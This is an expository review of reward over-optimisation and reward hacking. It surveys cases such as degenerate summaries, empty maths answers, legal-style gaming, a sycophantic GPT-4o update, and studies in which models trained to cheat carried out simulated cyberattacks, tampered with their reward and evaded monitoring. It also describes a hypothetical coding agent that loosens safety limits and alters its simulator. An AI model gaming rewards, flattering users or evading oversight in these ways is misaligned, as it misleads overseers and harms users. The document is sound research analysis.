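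One could also check whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that this check misses errors that are both shared and internally consistent, because they produce no contradictions.

A more powerful model can serve as an outside reference, but its own errors then affect the results. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families that could each be used this way. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. Many experiments on over-optimisation treat a single larger model's scores as the truth, so their results on open-ended prompts could depend on which model the researchers chose.

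Once a shared error is known, developers can sometimes remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five recent reward models and found biases towards length, overconfidence and agreeing with the user. Deleting a single direction from a model's internal representation reduced the length bias and some others, but did little to reduce the bias towards agreement. Corrections can also go too far, because people sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

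## What over-optimisation has done in trained systems

How much over-optimisation matters depends on how bad its results get outside the gold-reward experiments. If the worst result were a chatbot that writes too many lists, a developer could accept everything those experiments found and still think one reward model is good enough. Documented cases range from unreadable summaries to simulated cyberattacks, but not all of them bear on the argument about preference data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish rewards learned from people's preferences, rewards given by an AI judge and rewards computed by a checker, for example by running tests on code. A policy can hack any of them, but if the reward wasn't fitted to comparisons, the failure can't come from choosing one of several reward functions that fit the same comparisons.

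### Summaries that nobody would want

Stiennon and colleagues reported one of the oldest cases, and one of the few in which people judged the results. They trained their Reddit summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

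One policy, at a KL divergence of about 250 nats, began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nearly all the published examples follow the same template. Somebody stubbornly does something or puts it off, often despite an attempted compromise. This does damage in two ways, and the writer swears and begs for help ("pls halp"). Each part resembles part of a good summary of a plea for advice, which may be why the reward model gave these summaries high scores.

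The researchers say that these summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, but some of the details are wrong. A post about a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks became a complaint that she snoops, and a person who had been laid off became a "kid" who puts off finding a job for medical reasons.

A supporter of limited optimisation can fairly reply that 250 nats is absurdly far from the base policy, since a typical summary was about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely under the trained policy. The runs with ordinary penalties described earlier ended between 3.8 and 19 nats. Anyone who read a few of the bad summaries would also have noticed the problem, so the harm was negligible.

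The learned reward was also better than ROUGE, a hand-built measure that researchers often used to score summaries by how many words they shared with a reference. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the base models. On pairs from the trained policy, it agreed only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed 62% of the time.

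### A policy that kept apologising

In a more recent example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model trained on preference data accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy exploited this persistently, and its training collapsed. They illustrate the case with a single figure and report no separate measure of quality, so the evidence is anecdotal. The preference data may have led to the high scores for apologies if, for instance, the responses that raters preferred often contained an apology alongside a correction.

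In a related experiment, the researchers sorted policies' responses by hand into hacked and normal ones. The average similarity of the policy's hidden states was 0.45 between the two groups, compared with 0.67 within the hacked group and 0.75 within the normal group. Since people could tell hacked responses from normal ones, new human comparisons would probably have corrected the reward model. This suggests the problem was in how the reward model predicted raters' preferences rather than in the preferences themselves.

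### High marks for empty mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of these models as the only reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Both reward models were learned, but they estimate whether the reasoning is correct or likely to succeed, not which answer people prefer.

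With the first reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the second, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This happened because each solution received the second model's score for its worst step. Taking the minimum is meant to be cautious, but here adding a step could lower the total and never raise it. The safest strategy was therefore to write a single sentence that made no mathematical claim, which contained no error and so received full marks.

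The first policy did write full solutions. To find out why it scored higher after training, the researchers had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Changing only the style therefore removed about 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% doesn't show that the mathematics improved, because accuracy had hardly changed.

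A policy this small may be unable to solve many AIME problems whatever reward it is trained on, and the researchers did not train a comparison policy on correct answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much learning the bad rewards prevented, though it does show that a policy can earn a near-perfect reward score while solving few of the problems.

### A legal model that stopped answering

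In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately built a bad reward that gave points for legal citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and tested it on 320 new ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
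| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the fall of 43 percentage points comes from missing answers, so it is not good evidence that the model forgot the law. On the roughly 35 questions it still answered, the model did no worse than before, though that is too few questions to conclude much more.

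Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing to an answer is an optimal response to a reward like this one, assuming that leaving out the answer doesn't affect the style. But judging from their training logs, the answer may simply have been cut off. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the model was instructed to put its answer last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits, so the responses grew until they hit the limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this, but they leave that to future work. They also ran the experiment only once.

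Either way, the reward caused the failure, and there were no preference data. The case is still a useful warning because a learned reward model might also pick up surface features such as citations, which a lay rater may well prefer. An automatic check of the citations' format didn't help, since all 12 case names in one set of the trained model's responses passed it. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times.

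A small bonus for correctness would not fix such a reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed two points before a short, correct response could compete with a long, lawyerly one. It would be easier to ask for the answer first and cap the reward for length.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

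In all these cases, a developer who measured accuracy or asked a few people would have seen the problem. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case of over-optimisation that these checks can miss, because the policy also improves at its task.

Researchers trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of several. Its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed its instructions. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They also tested the policies on a physical robot, without further training.

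| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer, a learned reward model, made the robot better at opening the right drawer but also made it open the wrong one much more often. Training on a second learned reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. On the physical robot, the two main rewards differed by 14 points in wrong-drawer failures, plus or minus about 10.

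Before training, Robometer scored a random success by the initial policy higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one. It looked reliable overall because five in six failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognise.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 to opening either drawer and 0.1 to every other failure, and the KL weight is 0.5. Under the formula for the optimal policy, optimisation multiplies the odds of opening a drawer, right or wrong, by e^(0.4/0.5), or about 2.2, relative to the other failures. From the starting shares in simulation, successes would rise to 28% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to what the researchers measured. A bad outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than a good one, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it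 replaces.

Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

The result is awkward for developers who rely on early stopping. In another set of runs, the policy replaced other failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures from the first checkpoint the researchers examined. Because success was still rising, developers watching for true reward to peak and then fall would have had no warning.

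The correction in the last row of the table worked almost as well as the simulator's record. The researchers re-rendered each attempt with any objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places, so moving them earned no reward. This needs no human labels, but it requires knowing which kind of error to remove.

Opening the wrong drawer does little harm in a laboratory. It would be more serious if a robot that fetches medicines made the same kind of error while its success rate rose, because a developer who saw the rise might release it.

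### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

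OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully how the company came to release the sycophantic update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

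Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

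By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release.

Users in the trial seemed to like the finished model, so of the two faults described earlier, this is mainly the one in which raters favour responses that are bad for them. More clicks of the same kind would not have corrected this fault, and neither would an ensemble fitted to the same clicks.

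The diagnosis is not certain. A click records how someone feels about one answer at one moment, and the same person might object after a month of flattery. The trial's average could also hide a minority who disliked the model from the start. OpenAI gives no figures for these effects and calls its explanation an early assessment. Because the update changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed, or whether weaker optimisation against the same rewards would have been harmless.

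### From cheating at code to wider misconduct

A policy that games its reward might give bad answers and, worse, might learn that gaming is how to succeed. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by training models to imitate insecure code, with no reward involved. Some of the models then generated claims that humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice.

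In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect. They trained a model in coding environments that the company uses to train its products, and on synthetic documents. A later study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describes the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent.

The reward in the Anthropic study came from coding tasks, not a preference model, and the model could obtain it by cheating. The study therefore provides no evidence about how many reward functions fit a set of human comparisons. It is relevant here because it examines what a policy learns from successful hacking, which might not depend on where the reward came from. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that such training can teach a policy to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. If they are right, a policy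 that learned to exploit a preference model could generalise in the same way, but none of these studies tested such a policy.

The later study used reinforcement learning alone and found a much narrower effect. Its model learned to hack in particular contexts and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

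Another Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), falls between these two results. The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. These are by far the most harmful actions in any of the cases, though no real system was attacked. The model seems to have pursued a high score on its current task by almost any means, but the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond that task.

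All three results show that hacking can spread to new tasks, but they differ on whether it changes anything other than how a model pursues success. The 80 environments were chosen because they were hackable, so the outcome shows what a high rate of hacking can do, not what ordinary training usually does.

### How few cases test consistent reward functions

In most of these cases, the policy overproduced something that accompanies good work in ordinary responses, such as a plea for advice in a summary, a citation in a legal argument or a drawer sliding open. People could not tell from the training score when it had stopped accompanying good work. They found out from labellers, an answer key, the simulator's record or public complaints.

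The cases have much less to say about whether other reward functions consistent with the same data would have objected.

| Case | Source of the reward | Would another reward function fitted to the same data have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable summaries | People's comparisons | Possibly, but nobody tested this |
| Apologies | Preference data | Possibly, but nobody tested this |
| Empty mathematics | Learned estimates of correctness | Unknown, though the two models failed in different ways |
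| Legal style | A hand-written formula | The question doesn't arise |
| Wrong drawer | Learned judgements of camera images | Unknown, but a second reward model made the same error |
| Flattery | Users' clicks, among other signals | Unlikely, because users liked the responses |
| Cheating at code | Coding tasks | The question doesn't arise |

Only the summaries and the apologies look like cases of misread preferences, and neither did serious harm. The worst outcomes came from rewards that were not preference models, or from a preference that people actually had. These cases may understate the risk from ambiguous preference data, since developers who catch such a failure before release have little reason to publish it.

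The test proposed earlier would be easy to try on these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues released almost 65,000 comparisons and examples of the over-optimised summaries, so someone could fit a few dozen reward models to the comparisons, each with a different random seed, and see whether any of them gives the "pls halp" summaries low scores.

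## Would a more capable optimiser cause catastrophe?

In most documented failures, a policy overdid something fairly harmless and somebody noticed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy agree that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective usually resolves them. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning one that scores outcomes rather than actions. They say this applies to any objective that today's industrial training methods produce, including a reward model fitted to preference data.

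### Why competence can be worse than incompetence

The March paper compares an agent's results with two baselines. The first is the value an agent achieves when it knows neither what people want nor how its environment works. Such an agent gets very little done, so the world stays roughly as people have made it. The second is the value an agent achieves when it understands its environment and competently maximises a reward unrelated to what people want.

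For example, suppose an agent can follow any of 1,000 policies. Of these, 990 leave a city standing, which is worth 1, and the other ten each ruin it in a different way, which is worth 0. An agent that picks a policy at random leaves the city standing 99% of the time. An agent that knows where every policy leads, and maximises a randomly drawn reward, chooses among eleven outcomes. The standing city has the highest reward only one time in eleven, so this agent's average is 0.09. The second agent does worse because it can reach any outcome, and ten of the eleven are bad.

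The researchers set a safety threshold between the two baselines and count anything below it as a catastrophe. Their model gives worse outcomes than the similar one that Aouad and colleagues used to study preference data, because of the gap between the baselines. In the preference-data model, the base policy gets only an average response, so a policy that maximises pure noise does no worse than before, whereas an agent in a city can do much worse.

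The same researchers have since changed their minds about the second baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call it problematic because it relies on facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, and these aren't obvious. They now compare performance with two other values:

- The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent.
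- The orthogonal value is what they get from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it comes from the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe.

The degree of catastrophe is the value an agent destroys, as a share of the gap between these two values. In a small grid world, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduces the value to 3.9 has destroyed half of it. A robot that knocks over a vase destroys a tiny share. In Minecraft, where a player may spend months building a city, filling every cell with a random block would bring the value close to the orthogonal value. This would destroy the city, but it would almost never produce the city the player would most hate, which a malicious agent would build.

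These definitions no longer assume that a capable agent with an unrelated goal would cause a catastrophe, so anyone who claims this has to show it. The November paper doesn't rework the March theorem to fit these definitions.

### How much a safe proxy has to know

The theorem concerns the information that the proxy reward carries about the true reward, measured in bits. For each outcome, take the best chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment has of bringing it about, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible. Let p be the largest such chance for any outcome. Let v be the safety threshold and b the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the reward there. If an agent that maximises the proxy is to reach v on average, then

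$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b.

The March paper proves a simple case first, in which b needs no correction for the standard deviation:

1. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each is safe with probability b, independently of the others.
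2. Each outcome gets one of 1/p labels at random. Only the outcomes with one particular label are attainable, and the designer doesn't know which label that is when fixing the proxy.
3. The agent finds out the label and chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. In effect, the proxy has picked one outcome for every label in advance.
4. Without information, a pick is safe with probability b. Raising this to v takes at least as many bits about the group's rewards as the expression in brackets.
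5. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. The designer has to supply the bits for all 1/p groups.

Doing better in some groups and worse in others can't reduce the total, because the expression in brackets is convex.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.33 bits. Here is what the bound requires at several thresholds with the same baseline.

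| Greatest attainability p | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 210 bits | 2,300 bits | 5,500 bits |
| one in a million | 210,000 bits | 2.3 million bits | 5.5 million bits |
| one in a billion | 210 million bits | 2.3 billion bits | 5.5 billion bits |

A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit. If p is one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 therefore requires at least 2.3 million comparisons. If the rater picks the better outcome only 73% of the time, each comparison carries at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to nearly 15 million. A data set of 300,000 perfect comparisons could be enough only if p were at least about one in 129,000.

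For example, if a chatbot faces a million equally likely prompts, any particular pair of prompt and response has at most a one-in-a-million chance of coming up, so p is one in a million. The bound then requires 2.3 bits about each prompt. If the designer knew the prompt in advance, p would be 1 and 2.3 bits in total would be enough. A small p therefore reflects how little the designer knows about the situations the agent will face, not the agent's skill.

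### The coding agent

The March paper's main example is an agent that writes code for a system where a mistake could cause a blackout. An agent acting at random might cause minor problems, but it would need competence just to get a change accepted. Suppose instead that a capable agent maximises a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise the proxy reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

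A designer could forbid both changes after thinking of them. The researchers accept that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but say there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They estimate that describing one outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. Any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

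The formula doesn't require the designer to describe an outcome in full, so the terabyte figure is misleading. Picking out a safe outcome takes about log₂(1/b) bits, where b is the share of outcomes that are safe. That is 6.6 bits if one outcome in 100 is safe, and 332 bits if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ is. It would take terabytes only if nearly every detail of the logs had to be right. The figure of millions or billions is the stronger part of the argument, but it depends on p, which nobody has measured for a real task.

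### Goldilocks' law

The March paper also has a result, called Goldilocks' law, that supports limiting optimisation. It concerns an agent that starts from the policies that look best without any information and moves away from them under a KL penalty. If optimisation is weak enough, even a proxy carrying very little information can improve on this starting point, provided only that some of the starting policies might truly be better than others. But if the proxy carries fewer bits than the first theorem requires, then under that theorem's assumptions a fully capable agent maximising the same proxy would fall below the safety threshold.

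The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. As the optimisation pressure 1/β increases from zero, where β is the KL weight, the average true reward at first rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. For example, if the multiple is 0.1 and half of these policies are worth 0.9 and half 0.7, the variance is 0.01 and the rate is 0.001. Increasing the pressure from zero to 0.1 (β = 10) then raises the average from 0.8 to about 0.8001.

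So the theorem guarantees some gain, but that gain may not be useful, and the theorem doesn't tell developers where to stop. It also assumes noise that is less harmful than the systematic errors Gao and colleagues suspected in real reward models. The researchers point out that early stopping and KL penalties limit how much an agent learns about its environment, which also limits the good it can do. A KL limit may not even constrain the agent if the proxy has heavy-tailed errors.

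### Does the proxy have to learn every outcome separately?

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, which isn't true of real preferences. Under that assumption, learning that people dislike one blackout would tell us nothing about whether they dislike any other.

The researchers address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the greatest chance of attaining any outcome in a group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they always are, a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

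That is plausible for two outcomes that differ by one line in a log, but people also value very different outcomes alike, such as the many ways a power grid can stay up. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. With 10,000 outcomes in each group, the chance that an agent can attain at least one outcome in a given group is about 1%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 230. With a million outcomes in each group, the chance is 63% and the bound is under four bits. A low bound doesn't prove that the proxy is safe, but the theorem is no longer a reason to think it unsafe. The argument therefore depends on whether outcomes that people value alike also tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

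The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes gives no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt this. People have shaped the world to suit themselves, and evolution has shaped people to suit the world, so they want oxygen and live where it is plentiful. An agent that studies its environment may therefore learn something about human preferences without being told.

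### Pretraining, questions and rules about actions

The information in a proxy can come from pretraining as well as from comparisons, because the theorem's count includes whatever the reward model's starting language model had already learned about people from text. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 112 billion bits, far more than the 2.3 billion in the table. But only some of those bits concern human preferences, and they help only if the reward model uses them in its scores. Text written by people also covers ordinary situations more than those that a very capable agent could create. If only one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ is safe, the bound for p at one in a billion is about 166 billion bits, which is more than the model can hold. Pretraining might supply all the information required or only a fraction of it, depending on quantities that nobody knows.

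A second way to avoid the problem is to stop fixing the proxy in advance. In the simple proof, the designer needs information about every group only because nobody knows yet which one will be attainable. An agent that first found out which group was attainable, and then asked about it, would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. The researchers agree that their theory covers only a reward fixed before the agent learns about its environment, and they recommend online feedback. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), retell the story of King Midas with a genie that asks "are you really sure? even food?" before granting the wish. He suggests that an AI could save people effort by choosing between two long courses of action and explaining why, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. The limits of human feedback described earlier still apply.

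Rewards can also apply to actions. A rule such as "never alter the simulator" takes few bits to state and applies in every situation, however many outcomes are possible. Ordinary RLHF for a chatbot is closer to rewarding actions than to the March paper's setting, because the reward model scores the text the policy writes, not what happens to the user afterwards. The theory is more worrying for agents that earn reward for results over a long task. An agent banned from altering the simulator could still loosen the safety limits, so the designer needs rules broad enough to cover exploits nobody has thought of.

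Finally, a deployed system may not be maximising anything. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, which may leave it with a mix of habits instead of a single goal. The March paper leaves open whether frozen systems behave as if they were pursuing an objective.

### Catastrophic proxies that pass every test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, make a different argument that doesn't assume that rewards are independent. They argue that even if developers could check how often a proxy disagrees with human values across all possible states of the world, which is far more than anyone can do, some catastrophic proxy would still pass the check.

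In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a score of 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, yet an agent that maximises it always crashes the trains. With more switches, a single error affects a smaller share of the settings. In a continuous world, no limit on the share of states the proxy gets wrong is strict enough to prevent this, because the proxy can still have a very narrow spike at the worst possible state.

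Cross and colleagues also respond to an objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxies that omit something people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argued that a proxy might include everything people value but in simplified form. Cross and colleagues show that such a proxy can also fail if it trades one thing off against another at the wrong rate, as in the accuracy and reassurance example, where reassurance gets 51% of the weight.

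However, a proof that a bad proxy exists does not show how often training produces one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Their spike is unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may rule out spikes, but nobody has used this tendency to estimate how likely they are. The March theorem covers every proxy with too little information, not just contrived ones, but it needs much stronger assumptions.

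### Do more capable models hack their rewards more?

Wang and colleagues state in their survey that the risks of reward hacking grow directly with a model's capabilities. The measurements are more mixed.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests that the agent can see with scores on hidden tests in long coding tasks. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests. The stronger models' scores tended to drop less on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower there. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models. With the better of two reward designs, the lowest hacking rate was 11.9%, at 32 billion parameters. With the worse design, even the largest model improved in the wrong direction on average.

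*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an environment in which visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once models could also predict what the evaluator would accept. A weak model may fail to hack only because it can't work out how.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, warns against generalising about model size from such figures, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a cleaner comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time and a variant with more reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that the amount of optimisation matters, which is a separate question from capability.

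There is also some evidence that patching each exploit may not be enough. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Taylor and colleagues that training on low-stakes hacks led to new hacks and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models can clearly do such things, but that it is still unclear whether they would under natural conditions.

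None of these rates measures how bad the worst result could be. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained on raters' choices between game clips, learned to climb a ladder towards a key and then stay at the top. Van Roy explains that the raters had preferred clips that brought the agent closer to its goal, so it learned to value being close. This error did little harm in a game, but an equally small one can be ruinous in another environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves, for its stepping-stone example, that any fixed amount of this confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the lowest possible average reward if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

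### What would tell the views apart

Researchers could test the catastrophe argument by keeping the reward model fixed and varying only the agent's capability. They could use a simulated world with a known true reward, such as a Minecraft city that simulated players keep improving. They could fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then give it to agents that search progressively further ahead. If the argument is right, true reward will rise, peak and then fall well below its value with no agent. If true reward levels off or falls only a little, the argument is wrong for that world.

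Researchers could then patch each failure and retrain the agent. On the optimistic view, new failures become rarer and milder until there are none left to patch. If each patch instead leads to another failure that is just as serious, there are too many to fix one by one. Developers could track failures in the same way in deployed agents, but Cross and colleagues fear that a runaway system could arrive without warning. In that case, a reassuring trend among weaker systems would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

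Varying the number of comparisons as well would test the independence assumption directly. If ten times as many distinct situations require about ten times as many comparisons to keep a capable agent safe, the reward model is learning outcomes roughly one at a time, and the millions of bits in the table are realistic. If the number required soon levels off as situations are added, the reward model is generalising across them, and a practical amount of preference data might be enough.
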